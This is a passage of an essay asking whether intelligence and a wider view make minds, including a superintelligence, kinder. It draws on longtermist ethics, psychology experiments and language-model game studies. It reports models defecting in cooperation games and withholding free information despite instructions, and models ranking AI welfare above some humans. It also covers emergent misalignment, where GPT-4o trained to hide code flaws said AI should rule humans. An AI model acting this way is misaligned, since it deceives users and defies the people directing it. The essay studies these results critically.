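The gain exceeds the eight billion deaths only if the later risk is below about 1 in 22 million per century. This is a strong objection to anyone who makes such a calculation today, but a weaker one to a superintelligence, which might be able to keep humanity safe for a very long time. The future population could also be much larger. Torres cites estimates of at least 10⁵⁸ digital people across the universe, in which case the machine would kill everyone for any improvement in the odds greater than about 8 in 10⁴⁹.

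The calculation also assumes that future lives will be good. According to the forum post *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen thinks there is a non-negligible chance that suffering makes the world's total value negative. If there were a 10 percent chance that the average future life would be as bad as a good life is good, the expected gain of 10¹⁰ would fall to 8 × 10⁹, and the machine would have no reason to kill anyone. If the chance were above 50 percent, it would have a reason to prevent future lives altogether, as Metzinger's machine does.

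### Moral views that forbid the sacrifice

Most people would say that the machine has no right to kill eight billion people, even if the total came out better. On a view that gives people rights, no one may take a person's life just to bring about a better result. This rule protects people only if the machine treats it as a limit on what it may do. If the machine counted violations of rights as one more bad thing to minimize, it might kill everyone now to prevent a larger number of murders later.

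Another objection is to adding up different people's losses at all. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, describes a bystander who can save an unconscious man on a railway track by stopping a train, which will make all the passengers late. It seems wrong to let the man die, however many passengers there are. Each passenger suffers only their own delay, not the total. On Curran's view, people can therefore have a duty to save him even if letting him die would produce the better total.

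She applies this to a donor called Arthur. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for research that will halve a country's one in a million risk of an AI catastrophe. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. But each patient faces nearly certain death, while the research reduces each citizen's risk by only one in two million. And because the catastrophe would either kill everyone or not happen, the research will almost certainly save nobody. Curran thinks Arthur should help the patients. If he should, the machine's choice would be even harder to justify, because it would kill people instead of failing to save them, and it would give each possible future person at most a tiny chance of being born.

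Curran's view looks worse when the choice is repeated. Over a long life, a larger mind might face two million choices like Arthur's. Always choosing the patients would save 20 million people, while always choosing the research would prevent one catastrophe on average, saving 100 million. Curran distinguishes independent risks, where someone can expect to save real people, from a single shared risk, so she might accept the research as a policy across all two million cases. A larger mind may therefore sometimes have a better reason to add up small chances than a single donor has. But the machine's plan for humanity risks everyone's life on one small chance of success, with no other cases to average it against.

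Someone could also say that the machine should ignore very small probabilities. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. His contemporary Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million improvement is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but above Monton's, so the lives of everyone on Earth could depend on which threshold the machine used.

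Kosonen thinks such rules have serious problems. Someone can make a large risk look negligible by dividing it finely enough, for example into the chance of a fatal pandemic between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon. Or suppose many countries could each fire at an approaching asteroid, with a tiny chance of hitting it. If each country ignores its tiny chance, none fires and the asteroid hits Earth, though together they would probably have stopped it.

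No theory avoids every difficulty of this kind. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021), show that any theory of how to value risky prospects must do at least one of three unattractive things:

- recommend giving up a certain good, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormously better
- allow someone to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk
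- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C

A machine that only adds up expected lives does the first. With better forecasts, it would know how likely the enormous gain was, but not whether a chance that small was worth a certain sacrifice. It might still find a moral argument that no human has thought of, but it would do so by reasoning about ethics, and it could forecast events a billion years ahead without that reasoning.

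In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Häggström (2014) quotes, Bostrom considers an AI that maximizes pleasure. It might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", which is much like Pearce's blissful utilitronium, and humans would probably all die. Bostrom proposes setting aside a small preserve for humans, such as the Milky Way, which would sacrifice only a tiny fraction of the total pleasure. A machine that only summed pleasure would refuse this generous arrangement, because the Milky Way alone could support 10⁴⁵ digital people per century, by one estimate that Torres cites, vastly more than the number of humans saved. Pearce also recognized that impartial benevolence need not favor humans.

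### The big picture and the fine detail

People often imagine a larger mind as looking down from a great height. From an airplane, a traffic jam and the drivers' arguments look trivial, but the drivers also look tiny. A mind with that view might be above petty quarrels, but if it saw people only as dots, it would have no particular reason to be gentle with them.

Humans often have to choose between the big picture and the detail, because they can attend to only a few things at once. The director of a large hospital who studies the waiting times for every ward will not know that the man in bed 12 is afraid of needles. The man's nurse knows, but she may not know that the hospital is about to run out of beds. The subjects of experiments on whether abstract thinking makes people more generous have this limit.

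A much larger mind could know both the outlines of things and the details, and a mind that could see only the outlines would be smaller than one that could see both. Suppose the larger mind had one page of notes on each of the eight billion people alive. A human who read a page a minute without sleeping would need more than 15,000 years to read them all. As plain text, at about 2,500 characters a page, the notes would take up 20 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

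Torres also describes *psychic numbing*, in which people feel less empathy for victims as the number of victims grows. A fourth murder seems to matter much more than the 1,984,724th death in a war, though each is one person's death. To make a million deaths feel more real, Torres suggests writing the number out as 100,000 deaths, plus another 100,000, and so on. A larger mind that cared about the victims might not need this trick, since it could keep every one of them in mind.

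Anyone who wants to help a particular person needs to know details about them. A doctor has to know a patient's weight and allergies, and whether the patient will take the pills. The father in the story of the blue cup could be kind partly because he had noticed that his younger child had not slept. If he had thought only about how little any cup matters over a lifetime, he would have been calm but would not have helped much.

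Detail can even change who has the strongest claim to help. In another of Curran's cases, a doctor has five doses of a medicine. Bernard is ill and will die unless he gets all five. Five other people are healthy, but exactly one of them will catch the disease and die unless the doctor uses the doses to vaccinate all five. The doctor doesn't know which one. If the doctor compares each person's prospects, Bernard comes first, because he faces almost certain death and each of the others faces a one in five chance of it. A larger mind might be able to tell that Frances is the one who will fall ill. Her claim would then be as strong as Bernard's, but the doctor would have given him the doses and let her die.

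The slaughterhouse designer shows that knowing the details does not make someone want to help. Ignoring them does not either, and it makes helping harder for someone who wants to.

Even a very large mind would have to summarize, because no physical machine can keep track of everything. Its goal would partly determine what it left out. A machine that maximizes the number of good lives needs to track how many there are, and can treat one as a replacement for another. Metzinger's machine needs to track how much each creature suffers. Either machine could keep a complete record of the woman who built a boat, including what finishing it meant to her, and give that no weight when deciding whether people like her should exist.

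## People: do intelligence and a wider view make them kinder?

Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence, but researchers have run many experiments on people, who differ in intelligence and who take a wider view at some times than at others. If a wider view tended to make people care about more of those around them and beyond, more intelligent people should be kinder on average, and most people should behave better when they step back and think.

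### Intelligence and patience

Someone who takes $50 today instead of $60 next month is discounting the future, a tendency psychologists call *delay discounting*. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, pooled earlier studies and found that more intelligent people tend to do it slightly less. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, a later review, gives the average correlation across their 24 studies as −0.23. The correlation did not depend on how researchers measured discounting or which kind of intelligence they tested, but it was weaker when participants had only a chance of receiving the money they chose.

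A correlation of this size leaves many exceptions. If both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also be the more patient about 57 percent of the time, and nearly a third of people with an IQ of 130 will be less patient than average.

*Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* also found that, among nearly 400 older people without dementia, those with weaker cognitive abilities discounted future rewards more steeply, even after adjusting for income, education and health. This makes it less likely that intelligent people are more patient only because they tend to have more money and can afford to wait.

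The correlation could also arise because intelligent people are better at seeing that $60 next month is an excellent return on $50. In that case intelligence would only help them get the money they already wanted. Or it could arise because they care more about their future selves, which would mean that intelligence and goals are somewhat connected in humans.

Neither explanation involves kindness, because the person who waits is the one who gets the money. A burglar who watches a house for a month before breaking in is also patient, and the paperclip maximizer would displace humans only if it were patient enough.

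### Intelligence and cooperation

Patient players can benefit from cooperating in a repeated game if the other player is able to retaliate, so intelligent people might treat each other better for that reason alone. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested this in experiments with 792 students at the University of Warwick. Participants first took a reasoning test. In some experiments, the researchers then separated high scorers from low scorers, without telling them why, and had each group play for money two days after the test. After each round, a game had a 75 percent chance of continuing. When it ended, everyone got a new partner.

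In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who betrayed each other got 25 each. If only one betrayed, that player got 50 and the other got 12. The high scorers and low scorers cooperated about equally at first, but by the end the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the low scorers about 40 percent.

Proto and colleagues also tried three other games. In the *stag hunt*, two players who both choose the stag get 48 each. A player who chooses the hare gets 25 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses the stag alone gets nothing. In the *battle of the sexes*, one player gets 48 and the other 25 if they choose different actions, and both get nothing if they don't, so a fair pair will take turns getting the 48. The third game was a version of the battle of the sexes with a compromise that pays both players 48.

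| Game | Immediate gain from breaking a good arrangement | Difference between high and low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | High scorers cooperated much more |
| Battle of the sexes with a compromise | 4 points | High scorers compromised more |
| Stag hunt | None | None |
| Battle of the sexes | None | High scorers started taking turns slightly sooner |

High scorers did much better than low scorers only in games where breaking a good arrangement brought an immediate gain but a later loss. Proto and colleagues compare the low scorers' behavior to *goal neglect*, in which someone can state a rule but fails to apply it. In the prisoner's dilemma, low scorers were more likely to betray a partner just after both had cooperated. This gained them 2 points, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, they lost 23 points in every later round. After each round the game had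 a 75 percent chance of continuing, which means three more rounds on average, so they were risking about 69 points to gain 2.

This looks more like a difference in strategy than in kindness. High scorers were no more likely to cooperate in the first round, before they knew how others played. When the researchers asked participants whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. High scorers were also at least as quick to punish a partner who had betrayed them.

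High scorers seem to have cooperated when it was likely to benefit them. The clearest evidence comes from games with only a 50 percent chance of continuing after each round. Apart from one unusual session, high and low scorers both cooperated little in these games. Two players who trusted each other would still have done better by cooperating, but trust was riskier in a shorter game. A player might expect a partner either to cooperate until betrayed or to betray every time. With a 75 percent chance of continuing, that player does better by cooperating if they think the partner is at least 16 percent likely to be the cooperative kind. With a 50 percent chance, the threshold rises to 38 percent.

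Even a little concern for the partner would have changed this calculation. When the partner cooperates, a player who also cooperates earns 2 points less but gives the partner 36 more. A player who valued the partner's points at only 6 percent of their own would therefore cooperate with a trustworthy partner even in a single round.

Proto and colleagues also sorted some participants by *agreeableness*, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. Agreeable people cooperated more at first, but the difference faded as they played. Intelligence had no effect at first and a large one later. Agreeableness, the trait closest to kindness, thus affected how people treated a stranger, while intelligence affected how well they learned to keep a profitable arrangement going.

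Encouragingly, the high scorers did not exploit the others. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of player, both cooperated more and earned about the same. But these players did not know how their partners had scored.

In another experiment, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players both partners' intelligence scores (*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*). Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, because more intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew their partners were less able. This distrust may have been reasonable, since low scorers do break good arrangements more often. In a battle of the sexes where payoffs were not very unequal, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. A superintelligence would certainly know that it was dealing with weaker minds, so this experiment resembles its situation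 more closely than the one in which nobody knew the scores.

### Does a distant view improve moral judgment?

Another group of experiments tested the wider view directly, by asking people to imagine events as near or far away. The researchers used *construal level theory*, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly. For example, a year before a friend's wedding you may think of it as a celebration of love, but the day before, you wonder what to wear and how to get there.

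Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, reasoned that moral principles are abstract while excuses are usually details, so people would judge bad acts more harshly, and good acts more favorably, when the acts were distant. In one study, participants read about someone eating a dead pet, along with details that made this seem less offensive, and imagined it happening either tomorrow or next year. In another, they read about good acts along with details that made them seem less admirable, such as a fashion company that gave to the poor and sold more clothes as a result. All four studies supported the prediction.

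Gong and Medin then found the reverse. They had participants think about either *how* or *why* to stay healthy before judging similar stories. Considering *why* should make people think more abstractly, but the participants who had considered *how* judged more harshly.

Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, obtained the original materials from both teams and repeated four of the experiments with students in Belgrade. They then combined their data with the other laboratories' data. The numbers in brackets are the numbers of participants.

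| What the researchers varied | Original result | Result in Belgrade | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad acts happen tomorrow or next year | Harsher for next year (58) | No difference (116) | No difference (210) |
| Participants judge bad acts from their own viewpoint or someone else's | Harsher from someone else's (40) | Harsher from someone else's (105) | Harsher from someone else's (145) |
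| Good acts happen tomorrow or next year | More favorable for next year (47) | No difference (84) | No difference (131) |
| Participants first think about how or why | Harsher after "how" (34) | Harsher after "how" (48) | Harsher after "how" (163) |

Looking further into the future made no reliable difference to people's moral judgments. Taking another person's viewpoint made the judgments harsher, by a little under half a point on a five-point scale in Belgrade, and thinking abstractly made them more lenient. If all three are ways of taking a wider view, a wider view has no single effect on moral judgment.

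Harsher judgment is not kindness, since condemning a stranger for eating a dead pet helps no one. The father in the story of the blue cup was patient partly because he knew that his younger child had not slept. If Eyal and colleagues are right, people judging from a distance would be expected to overlook that kind of excuse.

In a study closer to the question, which Žeželj and Jokić mention, Agerström and Björklund reported in 2009 that people gave more weight to altruistic concerns, compared with selfish ones, when a situation was further in the future. Taking a longer view may have made people more altruistic, but it may also be easier to be generous when the sacrifice is far off.

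More recently, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) questioned whether distance makes people think abstractly at all. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, they ran four experiments with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They asked, in effect, whether people describe an action such as locking a door by its purpose (keeping the house safe) or by its steps (turning a key). The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that distance made people think more abstractly.

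| Kind of distance | Original study | Calderon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Other people instead of oneself | No direct original | −0.27 |
| Unlikely instead of likely events | No direct original | 0.03 |

The negative result for other people disappeared when the researchers accounted for some of the abstract descriptions sounding more positive than the concrete ones.

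Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the study's language, and that some of the instructions were weak or confusing. They reanalyzed some of the data, ran a new study, and report that distance in time does have an effect. They may be right, but that would not explain why distance in time had no reliable effect on moral judgment in the combined data.

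### What happens when donors think harder

People often give more to one person they can picture than to thousands they can't. In 1987, the American public sent over $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", who had fallen into a well in Texas, though the same money could have saved many other children. Psychologists call this the *identifiable victim effect*. A mind with a wide view should be able to see that the other children matter as much as Jessica. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) tested what happens when someone points this out.

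They approached 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania and paid each of them $5 for filling in an unrelated survey. Each person then got a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and description of a hungry little girl, and others gave statistics about hunger in Africa. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The average donations were:

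| | Little girl | Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people consistent, but they got there by giving less to the girl and hardly any more to the others. Singer's escalator of reason depends on people noticing that they have no good reason to treat one person's interests as more important than another's. But someone who notices this can respond by caring more about strangers or by caring less about the person in front of them. Small and colleagues point out that consistency doesn't determine how much anyone should give, so it can't settle which response is right. They concluded that "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", a line quoted in The Psychologist.

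People who had read the lesson did not report significantly less sympathy than those who had not. But sympathy and donations were more strongly correlated among people who saw the girl without the lesson (0.55) than in the other three groups (0.33 to 0.39). The lesson may have made people less willing to act on their sympathy without making them feel much less of it. This is only suggestive, because each group had about 30 people.

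Small and colleagues worried that participants might have read "people give more to individuals" as a hint that they gave too much. In a second experiment, with 99 people, half of the lessons said instead that people give *less* to victims they know only from statistics. The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%* reports that the average donation was still between $1.00 and $1.43 in every group. It also describes a third experiment, with no lesson, in which people gave $2.38 when they saw only an individual and $1.43 when they saw the individual alongside statistics. If these figures are right, showing people the bigger picture was enough to make them less generous.

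But other researchers have had trouble reproducing the identifiable victim effect, which the lesson was supposed to correct. Maier and colleagues repeated this research in 2024 and found no effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online register of replications. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different experiment on the effect with 2,003 Americans online. FORRT records that people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

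If people do not reliably give more to identified victims, teaching them about this tendency can't reliably reduce those donations. So the results from Small and colleagues don't show that thinking makes people callous. Their finding that the lesson did not increase donations to unidentified victims is also weak, because the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a 50-cent increase. The experiments give little support to the idea that thinking harder makes people more generous, but they do not rule it out.

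A larger mind might do better than these donors because it would be less prone to psychic numbing and could think about thousands of hungry children at once. But this would help the children only if it was already moved by the little girl in the letter.

### Railton's argument from psychopaths

Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, cites evidence that psychopaths, who apparently are not moved by moral considerations, have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. He suggests that learning moral values and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. A child who can't learn why it matters that another child is crying may also have trouble learning other things. If this is true of minds in general, an AI system with high general intelligence would probably respond to moral considerations too, and this responsiveness would be "not easily removed without serious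 impairment" of its other abilities.

This claim is testable, and it fits ordinary experience. Children learn much from people they love and want to please, and a child who did not care what anyone felt would miss many of these lessons.

But finding two deficits in the same people does not show that one ability depends on the other. A stroke can take away both speech and the use of the right arm, yet people who have lost an arm in an accident can still talk. A psychopath's brain may likewise differ in a way that affects both moral concern and some other kinds of learning. To show that general intelligence depends on moral concern, Railton would have to show that people without moral concern can't acquire general intelligence by any route.

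Some people are apparently intelligent without caring about others, since even Pearce grants that some sociopaths score well on IQ tests. Railton could answer that these people are bad at other things, such as learning from their mistakes or keeping friends. That may be true, but many of these failures could result from not caring. For example, a man who loses every friend he makes may know how to keep them but not care enough to make the effort.

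Dung again objects that a mind can understand morality without caring about it. Railton could reply that a mind learns to recognize cruelty partly by being bothered by it. Psychopaths would then be poor at recognizing cruelty, but those who are good at manipulating people seem to recognize it well enough to use it.

Dung reads Railton as arguing that a superintelligence would be moral by default, because the usual ways of building one would develop its intelligence and moral ability together. If so, psychopaths are only a rough guide to AI, because they didn't learn the way an AI system does. An AI system can learn about cruelty from millions of descriptions without ever having had a friend it could lose.

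### From people to larger minds

Even a strong connection between intelligence and kindness in people might not hold for a much larger mind, because human intelligence varies over a narrow range compared with the distance between a human and a superintelligence. Tomato plants grow faster at 25°C than at 15°C, but nobody would expect them to grow faster still at 80°C. Similarly, if the correlation between intelligence and patience continued in a straight line, a mind 100 standard deviations more intelligent than the average human would be 23 standard deviations more patient, but the correlation may not extend that far.

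Nearly all the people in these experiments can feel sympathy, guilt, and anger at cheats, and nearly all grew up depending on others. If intelligent people were kinder, it might be because they were better at acting on those feelings. The experiments therefore can't show how an intelligent mind without such feelings would behave. Psychopaths are the closest example, but even they have human bodies and needs, and they live among people who can put them in prison.

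The same limits apply to discouraging results. Lambrecht's players may have distrusted weaker partners because they were competing for small sums of money, and a much richer mind might not compete for them. Small's donors had only $5 and a few minutes to think. A mind with more time and imagination might reason its way out of callousness, though these experiments don't show that it would.

Dung suggests that intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI systems even if they are not in humans. If an AI system's final goals come from a reward function that its developers chose, it could become far more intelligent than any human without developing the link between intelligence and goals that may exist in people.

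## Language models: does greater capability bring better conduct?

Language models allow a more direct test. Developers release more capable ones every few months, so researchers can put older and newer models in the same situation and see which treat others better. Most of these experiments are games played for points, which show how a model acts but not whether it cares about anyone. But if greater capability brought kindness, the more capable models should at least act more kindly.

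### Sharing a lake

Early results looked encouraging. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested groups of five agents, all running on the same model, that shared a lake holding at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk about it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other versions of the game, about a pasture and a river, use the same arithmetic.

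Each model played 15 times, and the most capable models of the time did best:

| Model | Games in which the resource lasted 12 months | Average number of months it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |

Eight weaker models, including GPT-3.5, never made it through the year, and most of them ruined the resource almost at once.

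An agent that cared only about its own income would also have reason to limit its catch in this game. If each agent catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and each ends up with 20 tons, whereas catching 10 tons a month gives each agent 120 tons by the end of the year. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they could not work out how their catches would affect the group later. Capability therefore probably helped by improving foresight, much as it helped the high-scoring students in the Warwick experiments keep a profitable arrangement going.

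The agents did better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Singer expects reasoners to reach a similar question by themselves, but here the researchers had to ask it.

### Models that reason before they answer

In late 2024, developers began to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They are much better than earlier models at mathematics and planning. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four reasoning models with similar models that answer directly.

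One of their tests was a *public goods game*. Each of four players either keeps some points or puts them in a shared pot, which is doubled and split equally among all four. A player who puts in 100 points gets back only 50, but so does each of the others. The game lasts one round, so nobody can return the favor. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of this game and of a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

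| Answers directly → reasons first | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, though the difference was small for Claude. DeepSeek's model was already uncooperative without reasoning.

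Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o break the decision into steps. It contributed 96 percent of the time when it answered directly, and 33 percent of the time when it worked through 15 steps. Both results came from the same model, so a difference in training can't explain the drop. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which means keeping the points.

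Selfish play lowered earnings when groups played ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and taking a share of the others' contributions, and GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on. The reasoning model identified the gain from withholding points once, but not the cooperative strategy that would have earned all four players more.

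In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a longer public goods game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each agent starts a round with 20 tokens. The game multiplies contributions by 1.6 before sharing them out, so if all seven agents are in the same group, a contributor gets back about 0.23 of each token. Agents can choose a group whose members may spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

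| Player | Reasons first | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | – | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 |

The reasoning models again gave less, and o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time. But o3-mini gave more when the researchers set it to reason for longer. They ran the highest setting only once, so the trend is uncertain. If it is real, reasoning longer does not always make a model more selfish.

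Some of these models may have treated the game as an exam question. Developers train reasoning models on many problems with correct answers, and game theory textbooks give betrayal as the correct answer to a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A kind person can bluff at poker because everyone knows it is a game. Similarly, a model that keeps imaginary tokens might still behave well when someone's savings are at stake, and a model that is generous with imaginary tokens may not.

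### How newer models play

The models in those experiments are now old. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them with newer models and did not find a general fall in cooperation. The models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that was either generous or exploitative. Each model received information about the partner's reputation before playing and a picture of the partner's face after each round.

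Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8 percent of rounds and Claude 4.6, a reasoning model, in 56.7 percent. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 42.9 percent for GPT-4o to 54.4 percent for GPT-5.2. The newer models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent of the time with exploitative ones.

A control game suggests that the older models' generosity in other games is weak evidence of concern for the other player. In the *harmony game*, each player earns more by cooperating whatever the other does, so a selfish player and a kind one would make the same choice. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while the newer ones always did. Since the older models often turned down a gain that would have left nobody worse off, they may not have understood what they were giving up when they were generous in other games.

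The last round is the best test of motive, because the partner can no longer respond. With a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always betrayed. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise responded more to the partner's expression. These models all understood the harmony game perfectly, but they behaved very differently in the last round.

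Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found a similar pattern in a much larger experiment, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games. The models were about equally good at coordinating with others and not far apart in strategic thinking. But their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Successive generations of similar products even moved in opposite directions:

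| Product line | First generation tested | Next | Latest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | 50.3% (GPT-4o) | 38.5% (GPT-4.1) | 6.3% (GPT-5) |
| Google's Flash models | 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) | 56.8% (Gemini 3) |

The more capable models cooperated more among Google's models but less among OpenAI's small models, so testing only one of these groups could have led someone to the wrong conclusion about the other.

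Comparisons between models from the same company give some support to the view that greater capability brings better conduct. Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models. Affonso suggests that larger models may have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in the human writing they were trained on. That may be right, but a model's developer still predicted its cooperation better than did its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

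Affonso's last-round results partly differ from those of de Melo and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth and last round, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people in similar games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth. Gemini 3 therefore looked opportunistic in Affonso's experiment but loyal in de Melo and colleagues', which is a reason not to read too much into a single game. Affonso also allows that the Claude models may not have considered treating the last round differently.

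The rules of the game also strongly affect whether models cooperate. According to *CoopEval* (2026), recent models consistently betray each other in one-off dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Binding contracts and neutral mediators were the most effective ways to help capable models cooperate. Repeating the game was much less effective when partners kept changing. A self-interested player would behave the same way, since a contract protects it from betrayal and a stranger may never be able to reciprocate.

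*The Memory Curse* (2026) tested something close to a wider view by varying how many past rounds a model was shown. In one set of results, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when shown one past round and 25 percent of the time when shown 80, though its behavior varied a lot between runs. Gemma 3 12B cooperated 100 percent of the time with almost any amount of history. A longer view may not be a kinder one, as with someone who remembers every slight in a friendship for years.

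### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether language models cooperate when they gain nothing by refusing, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where a model gains by betraying its partner. Ten agents running on the same model each hold some pieces of information, and each has tasks that require pieces held by others. An agent can ask for what it needs and send what others ask for. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximize the group's total revenue.

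In Yoshida and Man's simulations, the Possessor helped only if it gave its partner's hunger enough weight to offset its own risk of going hungry. Here sharing carries no risk, so an agent that gave any positive weight to other agents' success should share everything, and so should an agent that gave it no weight but followed its instructions.

Several models completed fewer tasks than a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted. The program completed an average of 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent as many, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent, but the more capable o3 reached only 17 percent.

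To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had a program handle one half of the exchange at a time. If the program makes all the requests, the model only has to send what others ask for, so a poor result suggests it is unwilling to share. If the program answers all the requests, a poor result suggests the model can't do the tasks.

| Model | On its own | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
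|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's three models could do the work but apparently withheld information from other agents, and a small bonus for sharing made such models share more. Oddly, o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests on its own but completed only a third as many tasks when the program made the requests for it. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it, so unwillingness may not explain the whole shortfall.

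The researchers found almost no correlation (0.16) between a model's general ability, as users rated it, and how well its group did. With only eight models, only a correlation above about 0.7 would have been statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency in either direction. It does show that a fairly capable model can fail to help even when it would lose nothing by helping.

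### What more capable models prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, no single ranking fits their choices. The more capable models had fewer inconsistencies of this kind, so a ranking described their choices better.

The rankings were not always benevolent. GPT-4o, for example, valued human lives differently depending on the country people lived in, and some models ranked the welfare of AI systems above that of some humans. Nobody had deliberately taught them to do this. The models' answers to hypothetical questions may not predict how they would act, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. But the trend is consistent with Gibbard's example of Caligula. More coherent goals are not necessarily kinder, and a consistent preference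 for some people over others is more dangerous than an inconsistent one.

Affonso mentions the finding that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. Afterward, it sometimes gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and said that AI should rule over humans. This did not happen when the users in the examples had asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

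A hopeful reader could point out that the model seems to have learned something general about the sort of character who writes such code. If bad traits are learned together, good ones may be too, and a model that learned honesty in one area might become more considerate in others. This would fit Railton's suggestion that moral learning and other learning are entangled.

But the experiment links one kind of conduct to another, while Railton's argument depends on a link between conduct and intelligence. A small amount of further training made GPT-4o less benevolent without making it much less capable. It could still write code and hold a conversation. If good traits are linked, a mind might also lose them together.

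### Consistent failures and accidents

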